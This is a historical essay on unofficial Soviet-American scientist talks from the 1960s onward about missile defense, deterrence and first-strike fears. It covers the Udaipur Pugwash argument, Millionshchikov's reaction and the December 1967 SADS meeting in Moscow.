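# Cold War scientist dialogues and Soviet and American fears about missile defense

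## Missile defense, first strikes and unofficial talks

From 1964 until the end of the Cold War, Soviet and American scientists met unofficially to discuss missile defense, surprise attack and what each country thought the other was planning. Some of them advised their governments, but none could sign agreements on their behalf. Diplomats now call such meetings between people from rival states Track II talks. Most of these talks took place in the Pugwash conferences, the Dartmouth Conferences and a small bilateral group called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group (SADS). More exchanges followed when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", in 1983.

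An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming ballistic missile warheads. In the 1960s, many American scientists came to see such systems as dangerous, while Soviet leaders saw them as plainly humane. The two governments nevertheless signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, which banned nationwide missile defenses. How much unofficial talks between Soviet and American scientists contributed to the treaty is disputed.

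### How an ABM system works, and why it is cheap to beat

The problem of defending against ballistic missiles is as old as the missiles themselves. When German V-2 rockets began to fall on England in 1944, the defenders considered firing a barrage of anti-aircraft shells into the path of each one. Baucom (1989), who wrote *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* as the SDI program's historian, reports that they calculated it would take 320,000 shells to get one likely kill, and that the duds falling back on London would do more harm than the rocket.

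The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes three phases of flight in which a defense could try to stop an intercontinental missile. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket burns brightly and is easy to see, but the interceptor has to be close by. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for about 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, it re-enters the atmosphere and reaches its target in less than a minute.

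The defenses of the 1960s worked late in this flight. Radar picked up the approaching objects, a computer worked out where each was heading, and an interceptor flew to meet it and exploded its own nuclear warhead nearby. The American design of 1963, Nike-X, had two layers. A long-range missile called Zeus would attack at altitudes of 70 to 100 miles, and a very fast short-range missile called Sprint would intercept whatever got past it at 20 to 30 miles.

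The second layer was needed because of decoys. Space has no air to slow objects down, so a balloon and a heavy warhead travel together and may look alike to radar. An article in Scientific American lists what an attacker can release alongside a warhead: empty balloons, balloons with decoys inside, balloons with warheads inside, and clouds of radar-reflecting wire called chaff. Once these objects reach the atmosphere, drag separates the light ones from the warheads, but by then the defender has only seconds left. The defender must either waste interceptors on balloons or wait and risk firing too late.

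Adding warheads is an even simpler countermeasure. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so one launch may require several interceptions. An attacker can also bypass the defense. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, insisted that any ABM system come with fallout shelters, because the Soviets could explode weapons upwind of a defended city and the wind would carry the fallout into it.

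Interceptors could hit targets in tests. Baucom counts thirteen Zeus tests between June 1962 and November 1963, of which nine succeeded, three partly succeeded and one failed. McNamara still refused to deploy Zeus, because it could not distinguish warheads from decoys. In 1966 he put the cost of a full system at $25 to $30 billion and estimated that no reasonably priced defense could hold American casualties in a nuclear war below 50 million. A year later he estimated that the Soviets could overcome an American defense for about a quarter of what it cost to build. That ratio mattered more to the argument than any test result. Sixty years later, the American Physical Society still finds that no system developed so far has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental attacks.

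### Deterrence and the two kinds of strike

A first strike is a surprise attack that aims to destroy most of the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A country has a second-strike capability if it would still have enough weapons to devastate the attacker after absorbing such an attack. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability. In his ["Mutual Deterrence"] speech of September 1967, McNamara called the American version "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after a surprise attack. He also warned against using "first-strike capability" loosely to mean the ability to attack first, which any nuclear power has. The term properly means the ability to attack first and destroy the victim's ability to retaliate.

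The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive a first strike and get through missile defenses. McNamara said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of these delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The surplus allowed for weapons that would be destroyed or intercepted.

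Mutual deterrence is an uncomfortable way to be safe, since it needs both populations to stay exposed. In 1967, Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the American side of SADS, called it an "unpleasant code by which to live", but said it had worked (republished by the National Security Archive, 2021).

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. A builds a defense that can stop at most 80 warheads, and a first strike by A would destroy 900 of B's missiles.

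| B's attack on A | Warheads launched | Stopped | Arriving | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack, B strikes first | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 8% |
| Retaliation, A has struck first | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The same retaliation, two warheads per missile | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

Country A's missile shield would be nearly useless against a full, Soviet-style attack by country B, but very effective against whatever missiles B had left after A struck first. To B's planners, the expensive system therefore makes much more sense as part of a first-strike plan than as protection from a full attack. A's leaders may have no such plan and may only want to save some of their people, but B's planners cannot tell that from the hardware.

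B will then want to restore its ability to retaliate. Before the shield, it could count on 100 warheads arriving. If it builds more missiles of the old kind, and only one in ten survives, it needs 1,800 in total to get 100 warheads through, which means building 800 new missiles to cancel a defense that stops 80 warheads. Putting a second warhead on each existing missile is far easier and, as the last row shows, more than restores the old position. But it also gives B 2,000 warheads to aim at A's 1,000 missiles, two for each. A then has to worry about a first strike by B and has its own reason to build.

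The shield has ended what strategists call arms race stability and crisis stability. Under arms race stability, neither side has reason to answer the other's weapons by building more. Under crisis stability, neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Now, if war seems likely, A has reason to strike first so that it faces 20 warheads rather than 920, and B, knowing this, has reason to launch before it loses its missiles.

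The example leaves out a lot, including submarines and bombers. In 1967 the United States had 656 missile launchers at sea, most of them hidden at any time. With single-warhead missiles, A would also have to fire nearly all of its missiles to destroy 900 of B's. And 20 arriving warheads would still be a catastrophe, since the American Physical Society estimated that one over a large city could kill a million people. No sane government would feel safe with the result in the second row of the table. But military planners also had to consider governments that might not act sanely, and McNamara said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case".

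Official figures of the time also linked missile defense to a first strike. Baucom reports that McNamara, in his last annual statement on the defense budget, indicated that the planned American ABM system could not keep casualties from a Soviet attack below 100 million unless the United States struck first. Soviet readers could have seen the link from that statement alone, without an invented example.

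The idea persists. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) list the smaller attacks that some American experts want a limited shield to handle, including a North Korean attack, an accidental launch and "a ragged retaliation", which is the second row of the table. In a companion article, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that rivals respond to what a defense might do later as well as to what it can do now, so a shield that never works can still lead them to build more warheads. Lamb and Grego oppose the program, but this argument does not depend on their opposition, because weapons take years to build and a planner who waits until the other side's shield is proven will respond too late.

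### The case for defending people

Most people's first thought, however, is that a government should protect its citizens if it can, and that the danger comes from the weapons that kill them. Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, made this argument to reporters in London in February 1967. An antimissile system may cost more than an offensive one, he said, but "it is intended not for killing people but for saving human lives". That June, over lunch at the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained to him why missile defenses were destabilizing. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin turned red, pounded the table and answered, "Defense is moral, offense is immoral!" McNamara believed he was sincere.

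Many Americans agreed with Kosygin. According to Time's *The ABM*, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a full ABM system might save 50 to 80 million American lives in an all-out war. The Army held that a defense would strengthen deterrence because Soviet planners could no longer be sure which warheads would get through. A defense might also limit the damage from a smaller enemy. McNamara himself estimated in 1966 that a Chinese attack in the 1970s might cause 6 to 12 million casualties, and that a system costing around $11 billion could cut this to 2 million or fewer.

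McNamara replied to Wheeler that the reduction in deaths would be temporary. In the speech that the U.S. Department of Defense released as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he said that if the United States deployed a heavy system, the Soviets would have a strong reason to add offensive weapons until they had eliminated the American advantage.

The disagreement depends largely on relative cost. If stopping a warhead costs four times as much as adding one, the rival can always afford to restore its ability to retaliate, and missile defense leads to larger arsenals. If stopping one becomes cheaper than adding one, McNamara's reply fails and Kosygin's position is stronger. According to a CIA history of the Soviet program, Soviet delegates to the first SADS meeting, in June 1964, held that "the defense can catch up with the offense". That view was plausible. At the end of that year,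 a commission that McNamara had set up under Lieutenant General Austin Betts told him that offensive and defensive technology were roughly equal, and that missile defense would not upset mutual deterrence.

However, even if a defense were cheap and effective, one side would probably deploy it first. Until the other side caught up, it would face the situation described in the second row of the table.

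### The systems at issue

Five systems come up again and again in the talks.

- The Moscow ABM system used a nuclear-tipped interceptor that NATO called Galosh, which the Soviets first put on parade in 1964. They seem to have planned 128 launchers in a ring about forty miles from the center of the city, and cut this to 64 in 1968.
- The Tallinn line, named after the capital of Estonia, was a chain of SA-5 anti-aircraft missiles that the Soviets began to deploy in 1963. American analysts argued for years over whether it could also stop ballistic missiles.
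- Sentinel was the "thin" American system that McNamara announced in September 1967, officially against a future Chinese attack.
- Safeguard was President Nixon's revision of Sentinel in March 1969. It used much the same equipment but moved it away from the cities, starting with two missile fields at Malmstrom and Grand Forks Air Force Bases. The United States closed it in early 1976.
- SDI, which Reagan announced in March 1983, was a research program to find out whether a comprehensive defense, much of it in space, was possible. Scientists attacked it on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds, as the introduction to Garwin, Pike and Velikhov's *Space weapons* notes.

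The logic of the worked example also applied to American planning against Soviet defenses. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff wrote that a "very small number of missiles" with chaff and decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow defense. It later turned out that the system could handle only six or seven incoming missiles. Yet by early 1968 the US Strategic Air Command had assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of its land-based force, to destroying Soviet ABM sites, according to *Missile Defenses Then and Now*, a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted.

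The Tallinn line shows even more clearly how poor information fed fear. According to a summary by the U.S. State Department's historians, the Joint Chiefs cited early, ambiguous intelligence about the line as proof of hostile Soviet intent and as a reason to build Nike-X. Later evidence showed that the system was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation.

In planning Safeguard, the Nixon administration tried to consider how a missile defense would look to the Soviets. Interceptors around missile silos help a country retaliate by protecting its missiles from attack, without reducing its rival's ability to retaliate against cities. Nixon thought this was the option the Soviets were least likely to find provocative. But the plan also allowed for more sites, and for the expanded system to become the basis of some general protection against Soviet missiles. A Soviet planner could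 reasonably have wondered whether the radars were meant to defend silos or to support that broader protection.

### Positions and fears

A side's stated position, which is what it officially demands or defends, can differ from its underlying fear, which is the danger it is trying to avoid. In 1967 the official Soviet position was that missile defense was harmless, and the American position was that both sides should give it up, but their fears were nearly the same. McNamara wrote in a draft memorandum to President Johnson that each side appeared to regard the other's forces as a possible means of striking first. He worried about Soviet defenses in combination with missiles accurate enough to destroy Minuteman silos, since the American missiles that survived might then fail to get through.

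Positions can also hide motives other than fear. Sentinel was officially a defense against China. Twenty years later, McNamara said he would like to strike that part of his speech from the record, and that he had included it only because Congress was pressing him to build a bigger system. The physicist Richard Garwin called Sentinel an "anti-Republican" system, referring to the coming election. Soviet analysts who searched the speech for American strategy were reading a text shaped partly by domestic politics.

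Unofficial talks might be expected to help here because a scientist speaking for himself, unlike a diplomat, does not have to defend the official position. He can explain its purpose or admit that he does not believe it. Evidence is needed to establish whether the scientists actually did this, and how far the Soviet participants could speak for themselves.

### Pugwash, SADS and Dartmouth

Pugwash grew out of a manifesto against nuclear war that Bertrand Russell wrote and Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died. Russell made it public in July 1955, and it called on scientists to meet. Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio businessman, offered to pay for a meeting at his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, and the first conference took place there in July 1957. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, puts attendance at 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States,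 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and Japan. About 70 percent were physicists, and several had worked on the American atomic bomb, as Joseph Rotblat had. They came in a personal capacity and met without the press. Rotblat and his colleagues thought the meeting would more likely than not break up in disagreement, but it ended with a decision to hold more.

The Soviet Academy of Sciences sent eminent people to Pugwash, including the physicists Lev Artsimovich, Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm and the aircraft designer Alexander Tupolev. Rotblat describes them as influential in Moscow and unafraid to speak their minds, though he ran Pugwash for many years and was not a neutral witness. By his account, Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash in 1960 to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was obvious propaganda and got the request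 turned down. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. Topchiev was a party member and had delivered the official request, but he also knew that Pugwash would be worthless as a channel if the West stopped believing in it.

Some American participants thought meetings of ten countries were too large. In 1961 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began to organize a Soviet-American group. Its official name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but members mostly called it SADS. Doty, who had been at the first Pugwash conference, became chairman in 1963, when the Ford Foundation provided money. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy's guide to the group's files, lists the first joint meeting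 as an off-the-record one in Cambridge in June 1964, with anti-missile systems among the subjects. Other meetings followed until 1975, including one in Moscow at the end of December 1967.

The American members had ties to their government. In September 1968, Doty, the chemist Franklin Long, and two former White House science advisers, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, sent a cable to Millionshchikov. Wiesner was one of the scientists whose arguments against adding weapons had reached McNamara by 1964. The group's files also contain reports, seminar papers and notes of meetings in Washington. The Soviet Academy was an arm of the state, so the talks were unofficial in a different sense for the Soviet participants than for the Americans.

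Norman Cousins, the editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, started the Dartmouth Conferences in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Most participants were public figures such as writers, editors, business people and former officials, and scientists were a minority. Missile defense was one topic among many, and most participants saw it mainly as a political question.

It is hard to establish how much any of this changed policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that many of the relevant records remain secret and that an informal channel leaves few traces of its effects. Following James Voorhees, the historian of the Dartmouth Conferences, they distinguish direct influence on a government's policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which it makes policy. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of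 opinion and may also have influenced policy directly.

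## American scientists argue against missile defense in 1964

The idea of asking the Soviet Union to give up missile defense began partly as a joke. Jack Ruina ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and part of his job was to develop the best missile defense he could. In November 1961 he explained to President Kennedy what the Nike Zeus system could and could not do. Around that time he heard Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, suggest telling the Russians not to build a defense so that the United States would not have to build one. Ruina tells the story in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (1986). He and two or three colleagues turned the suggestion into a four-page paper. His superior, Harold Brown, found it a little intriguing but did not think it would succeed. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's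 deputy, liked it, but nothing more had come of it when Ruina left for a university post in the summer of 1963. Ruina's group had in mind a tacit understanding in which each side would hold back and watch the other do the same, and a treaty seemed too remote to discuss.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann of the California Institute of Technology reached the same view in classified summer studies in 1962 and 1963, but he had no more success in Washington. In *Anti-ballistic missiles and strategy*, he recalls that his study group's 1963 report was so secret, because it included estimates of how many nuclear weapons existed, that very few people read it.

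Soviet scientists had already heard a version of the argument in September 1963, at the Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, according to letters that Dyson and Meselson (1963) exchanged the next month. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, wrote a short paper there, based largely on the physicist Freeman Dyson's analysis. It warned the Russians that a Soviet missile defense might provoke the United States into "a very undesirable response". Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion program, was delighted with the paper. He said that in a world of pure scientists everyone would accept it at once, but that ordinary people want to protect their homes and families, and it is very hard to persuade them not to spend money on defenses. Dyson similarly replied to Meselson that he had rejected a mutual agreement against missile defense because he thought it impossible, though not undesirable.

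### The argument at Udaipur

Ruina, Gell-Mann and Carl Kaysen, who had recently been deputy to Kennedy's national security adviser, presented the case against missile defense at the next Pugwash conference, held in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, may have been hearing it for the first time, since he does not appear among the participants at Dubrovnik.

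Ruina and Gell-Mann remembered the presentation differently. Ruina said he first gave the argument as a talk, which sounded so unreal to the Russians that they blamed the interpreter and asked him to write it down. He and Gell-Mann then wrote the paper overnight. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, Gell-Mann said all three Americans presented a paper, after first showing it to the Soviet delegation as a courtesy. But both men remembered giving the Russians a written text and getting a reply afterwards. Ruina said the paper appeared in the conference proceedings.

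As the two men restated it decades later, the argument had five premises:

1. No defense can stop every warhead, and a single one is enough to destroy a city.
2. With the technology of the time, it cost an attacker far less to add warheads and decoys than it cost a defender to stop them.
3. A government that sees its rival build a defense will fear that its own retaliation might fail, and will add weapons.
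4. A defense that is hopeless against a full attack might cope with the few missiles left after a first strike, so it makes striking first more tempting.
5. If one side builds a defense, political pressure will force the other to build one too, even if its experts advise against it.

They concluded that both countries would be safer if neither defended its cities against missiles.

Ruina explained the first premise by comparing nuclear war with the Battle of Britain. The British shot down only about a tenth of the German bombers in each raid. This was enough because a bomber lasted only about ten raids and could do limited damage in each. If 100 bombers each carried one hydrogen bomb, a defense that stopped half of them, which Ruina called an unheard-of figure, would still let 50 through.

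To support the second premise, he pointed out that a good decoy weighed only a pound or two. American analysts also thought that a large Soviet rocket might carry as many as thirty warheads. A few such rockets fired together could send sixty or seventy warheads at one area within a minute or two, enough to overwhelm even Nike-X.

The third premise was a prediction, and much of the disagreement in Washington was about whether it was right. Supporters of Nike Zeus calculated that it might save 10 or 20 million American lives, and argued that this was worth some $20 billion. Ruina found this hard to answer. He replied that the calculation assumed the Soviets would change nothing in response, but acknowledged that his own case assumed they would find it easy to build more missiles and would certainly do so. The later American reaction to the Moscow system partly supports him. The Strategic Air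 Command assigned far more missiles to the system than it could have stopped, although aiming existing missiles at a new target is a milder response than building new ones.

The fourth premise uses the same reasoning as the worked example in the previous section. Gell-Mann described it in almost the same terms in *Woods Hole; working on classified problems*, saying that a country might hope to cope with what remained of its enemy's force, but never with the full arsenal.

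The first four premises show that missile defense is a bad investment and dangerous, so a government that accepted them could decline to build one whatever its rival did. The fifth premise explains why the Americans needed to talk to the Russians. Ruina thought that the right technical response to a Soviet defense was to learn how to penetrate it, but that politically an American government could not appear to do nothing while the Russians built one. Three years later, McNamara announced Sentinel under pressure from Congress, which suggests that Ruina was right.

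The argument applied only to defending cities. Ruina thought that protecting small, hardened targets such as missile silos was a different matter. The argument also depended on the technology of the time. He said that a perfect defense would have been fine, but he saw no prospect of anyone building one.

### The Soviet reply

According to Gell-Mann, the Americans met the Soviet delegation for breakfast outdoors, beside the lake. Most of the Soviet scientists were afraid to speak, and nobody said anything until after coffee. Then Millionshchikov recalled a remark by the physicist Niels Bohr that a theory must be crazy to be correct. The American paper amply met this requirement, he said, because it was "completely crazy". He said that people in Moscow recognized him from his pictures and asked what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles, and that he promised them a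 defense that would let them sleep at night. If the Soviet government adopted the American policy, he said, "it would not receive a single vote at the next election". The Americans, knowing that Soviet voters had only one candidate to choose from, tried not to laugh too loudly.

Ruina remembered a milder answer. He recalled the Russians saying that they could follow the logic but found it very strange, and that the proposal made no sense politically. They also called the logic intriguing, which Ruina took as "a spark of acceptance". The two accounts may be more similar than they seem, because in Bohr's joke an idea has to be crazy to be right, and Millionshchikov was telling it to a theoretical physicist who would have known that.

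Millionshchikov's main objection, as Gell-Mann reports it, was that people threatened with missiles want protection and expect their scientists to provide it. Artsimovich had said the same at Dubrovnik, even though he liked the American argument. Neither man mentions the Second World War in these accounts, but it had ended less than twenty years earlier, after killing about 27 million Soviet citizens, and German bombers had attacked Moscow. This history probably helps explain why a proposal to leave the city undefended on purpose sounded absurd, and why a Soviet official would not want to be the one to recommend it.

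Millionshchikov also dismissed the American calculations as "exchange ratio arguments from the Rand Corporation". Rand was a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, so a Soviet scientist had some reason to distrust it. The United States was also developing Nike-X, and the Americans at Udaipur could not say that their government agreed with them. Ruina knew that some people in the White House and the arms control agency liked their idea, but he did not know what McNamara would think of it.

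### Who would gain from a ban

The Soviet Union also had a strategic reason to be wary. In the same month as the Udaipur conference, the United States proposed at the disarmament talks in Geneva that both sides freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic weapons, including anti-missile missiles. (Ruina said that he and his colleagues were acting long before the government was involved. That may be true of a ban on missile defense alone, but American officials had already proposed limiting defensive weapons as part of a wider freeze.) The British science journalist John Maddox described the Soviet response in the July newsletter of Pugwash (1964) as lukewarm at best. He did not find this very surprising, because a freeze would make the American lead in strategic weapons permanent.

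A ban on missile defense alone would also have left that lead in place and allowed the United States to extend it. Neither Ruina nor Gell-Mann reports that Millionshchikov raised this point at Udaipur, but it is a reasonable inference from the Soviet attitude at Geneva. Whether a ban would have hurt the weaker side, however, depends on who was going to build defenses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one country has 800 missiles and the other has 200, and that each builds a defense able to stop 80 missiles. The defenses would stop a tenth of the stronger country's missiles but two-fifths of the weaker country's, so a ban on both would help the weaker country more. But if only the weaker country is building a defense, a ban would make it give up the chance to stop 80 of the 800 missiles aimed at it, in return for only a promise that its rival will not build a defense later.

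In early 1964 the second case was closer to the facts. The Soviets had begun a defense around Leningrad, which they later took down, and another around Moscow, while the Americans had deployed nothing. Some of Ruina's colleagues in Washington therefore expected the Soviets to refuse a ban, since it would mean giving up an apparent lead. Soviet planners who looked further ahead might have worried more about what American industry could build once it started. That would have been a good reason to accept a ban, and the Americans could have emphasized it more.

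### The minimum umbrella

The Soviet Union had its own proposal for reducing the danger of a nuclear attack, which Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, presented at the United Nations in 1962. The two great powers would each keep a small nuclear force during disarmament as protection against cheating. Americans called such a force a "minimum deterrent", and the Soviet version became known as the "minimum umbrella". Participants at Dubrovnik discussed destroying all other nuclear delivery vehicles as a first step. According to the October newsletter of Pugwash (1963), the remaining force would be large enough to deter an attack but too small for an aggressor to wage a major nuclear war.

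A ban on defenses would have left the American lead in offensive missiles in place. Under the umbrella proposal, both countries would cut their arsenals to the same small number, so the lead would disappear and neither side could hope to win by striking first. The Russians had much the same concern about surprise attack that lay behind the American argument, but they blamed offensive missiles rather than defenses. At Dubrovnik they proposed keeping the umbrella until the final stage of disarmament.

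However, the Russians at Dubrovnik also included missile defenses for cities in their definition of the minimum deterrent. Meselson wrote to Dyson that this startled some of the Americans, who tried to explain that the defenses would make the deterrent unstable. He had heard that their arguments made little impression.

The Americans had a strong point. The defense in the earlier example could stop 80 warheads, so if each side kept only 50 missiles, it could in principle stop all of them, and neither country could deter the other. Even a modest defense therefore becomes more dangerous as the cuts in missiles deepen. But the Soviet combination also made some sense. The umbrella was meant to guard against a country that hid some missiles while claiming to disarm, and a modest defense might well stop a handful of hidden missiles, although it would also cancel the honest side's deterrent.

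The Udaipur conference left this disagreement unresolved. Its public statement, printed in the April newsletter of Pugwash (1964), called the umbrella one of the most helpful routes to a disarmament agreement and welcomed the Soviet offer to extend it to the end of the process. Most of the statement concerned aid and science for developing countries. It did not mention missile defense, so its readers would not have learned from it that the Americans had proposed giving up missile defense or that the Russians had found the idea crazy.

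The umbrella was also on the agenda for the next Pugwash conference, planned for September 1964 in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, with about 90 participants. The agenda did not list missile defense as a separate topic, and the Americans pursued it instead in the smaller SADS meetings. At the first of these, in June 1964, Soviet delegates maintained that defense could catch up with offense. This directly challenged the second American premise. It was also a more useful answer than the one at Udaipur, because the two sides could test it against facts about radars, decoys and costs.

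### Whether Millionshchikov changed his mind

The most direct evidence that Millionshchikov changed his mind in 1964 is another story Gell-Mann told, recorded in 1997 for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews. In the summer of 1964, Gell-Mann attended a particle physics conference at Dubna, north of Moscow. He was working alone in the cafeteria when he saw Millionshchikov going from table to table, looking for someone. Millionshchikov sat down with him and asked whether he remembered the meeting in India, the paper on missile defense and what Millionshchikov had said about it. Gell-Mann answered that he would never forget it, because Millionshchikov had called the paper completely crazy. Millionshchikov said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and left.

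Millionshchikov was not a particle physicist and had no role at the conference, so Gell-Mann concluded that he had come to Dubna only to deliver this message. He also concluded that someone had gotten the American argument into the Soviet establishment.

Gell-Mann told this story thirty-three years after the event, and it is suspiciously neat. The date is probably right, because he remembered trying to make sense of an experiment by James Cronin and Val Fitch that had found a small violation of a basic symmetry in physics, and that result was new in the summer of 1964. His explanation of the visit is a guess, and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy could easily have had other business at a large physics institute. The remark "not so crazy" also falls well short of agreement.

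Millionshchikov may have thought from the beginning that the American paper had some merit, and waited until he could safely say so. At Udaipur he spoke in front of his delegation, most of whose other members were too frightened to talk, whereas at Dubna he spoke to Gell-Mann alone. Alexander Topchiev had likewise taken one position officially and another in private on the Moscow congress of 1960.

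Ruina does not mention a change of mind in 1964. He recalled that the Soviet side rejected the idea again at the small meetings after Udaipur, though never without considering it, and began to accept it only around 1966 or 1967. The Soviet delegates' claim in June 1964 that defense could catch up fits his account. That claim does not contradict Gell-Mann's story, since one man can have doubts before his delegation does, and the Dubna conversation took place later that summer. But it suggests that the American argument had not yet persuaded the Soviet establishment.

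In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that American scientists made their case in conversations in 1964, and that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov "subsequently" helped persuade their government. His account adds less than it seems to. He gives no date for the government's change of position, and he became involved in talks with Soviet scientists only in the 1980s. His reference list shows that he relied on a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff. The minutes of the SADS meeting of December 1967, where Millionshchikov himself looked back on 1964, are much closer to the events than any of these recollections.

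By the end of the summer of 1964, Millionshchikov was probably willing to tell an American in private that the argument deserved to be taken seriously. The evidence does not show that he accepted the argument or had recommended it to anyone in Moscow.

Gell-Mann's account of what came next makes the Soviet change look faster than it was. In *A meeting in Moscow*, he says that Kaysen, Doty and George Kistiakowsky discussed missile defense in Moscow with Soviet science officials and, he thinks, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He gives no date and was not there. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, he says the idea of a ban then "caught hold a little bit in both governments", and that McNamara raised it with Kosygin at Glassboro "the next year in '65". The Glassboro summit took place in June 1967, nearly three years after the conversation at Dubna,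 and Kosygin still rejected the American case there.

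## What each side said it feared in Moscow in December 1967

The fullest record of Soviet and American scientists discussing their fears is the minutes of a SADS meeting at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, six months after Kosygin pounded the table at Glassboro. The minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), fill about fifty pages. One of the Americans took them, mostly paraphrasing the speakers, so they reflect an American's understanding of what the Soviets said, probably through an interpreter.

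### The table and the back row

Seven Americans met with ten Soviets. Doty led the American side, whose other members were Wiesner, Long, Ruina, George Rathjens, Henry Kissinger and Benjamin Brown, the group's secretary. Rathjens evaluated weapons at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon. Kissinger was then a Harvard professor and a consultant to the White House. Millionshchikov led the Soviet side, which included Artsimovich and Kapitza as well as Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, and Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Soviet Academy's institute for the study of the United States.

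Another nine Soviets sat in the back row and took no part in the discussion. Some stayed throughout and others came and went. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* gives the posts of most of them. Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov of the General Staff handled disarmament questions with the Foreign Ministry, which was represented by Mikhail Shelepin. V. M. Karetnikov was a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programs. Stepan Korneev worked for the Academy of Sciences and was a KGB colonel. The list also identifies a man named Sokolov as the first deputy defense minister, but this may be a mistake because Sokolov is a very common surname.

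The minutes, which misspell Aleksandr Shchukin's name throughout, describe him as an academician from an electrical engineering institute in Leningrad. He was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission. Shchukin did much of the Soviet talking about missile defense, and the Americans may not have known that he helped run the Soviet weapons program.

The observers must have made the Soviet scientists more careful, but their presence also meant that the American case reached the General Staff and the weapons planners directly, so Millionshchikov did not have to relay it and risk seeming to endorse it.

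### How unofficial the talks were

Both governments knew about the meeting in advance. Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara in October that his Soviet contacts had told him the idea had "been cleared with Kosygin". They had also said that official talks probably could not begin before the 1968 American presidential election, but that scientists could start private technical talks right away. If this was true, the Soviet government was using the scientists to open a discussion that it was not ready to hold itself. Doty added that he could not be sure how his channel connected to decision-makers in Moscow.

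In the same letter, Doty said that the Americans had always kept the US government informed and had benefited from its briefings. He asked McNamara to name someone in the Pentagon who could help them judge which contacts would be useful and "free of any features that would be contrary to US interests". The American Academy's guide to the group's files lists Washington briefings before the group's 1966 meetings in West Germany and India.

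On 5 December the group met officials from the State Department, the arms control agency and elsewhere. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting*, the prevailing view was that the best result the trip could produce was a Soviet agreement to hold official talks. The officials also went through the Soviet weapons that puzzled them and suggested things to say. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official who saw the group afterwards, advised against any formal link with the American embassy and told them to find an interpreter elsewhere. He also suggested that they stop using the word "freeze", which had acquired a bad name. (Millionshchikov used it himself when he read out the agenda.)

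The officials had told the Americans that if MIRVs came up, the group could properly describe them as a penetration aid, a response to uncertainty about the Moscow system and the Tallinn line. Ruina described them that way on the first morning, but he added that missiles with several warheads can do more damage than missiles with one, so the other side might see them as meant for a first strike. The briefing notes acknowledge that the Soviets might find MIRVs destabilizing, but they do not suggest telling them why.

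Doty said at the start that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the Johnson administration's, but that its members would speak as individuals. Where necessary, they would distinguish their own opinions from those of the administration and the American public. No Soviet participant offered a similar distinction. The Soviets labeled a few remarks as personal, such as Khvostov's opinion that inspection could wait until the later stages of disarmament, but on most points the Americans could not tell whether a Soviet participant was giving his own view or following instructions.

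Kissinger's role was the hardest to classify. Much of the meeting concerned Vietnam, and he proposed a way to start negotiations. A go-between would announce, as his own understanding, that peace talks would follow an end to the bombing and that North Vietnam would not send more troops south in the meantime. The United States would tell the go-between privately that the halt was unconditional. The proposal was unusually specific for a professor speaking for himself. In the Nixon Foundation lecture *Nixon Diplomatic Back Channels* (2017), the historian Richard Moss says that Kissinger first attempted a back channel on a trip to Moscow under President Johnson, and his program notes date an attempt to use one for peace in Vietnam to 1967. The December meeting fits this description, but Moss may have meant another trip.

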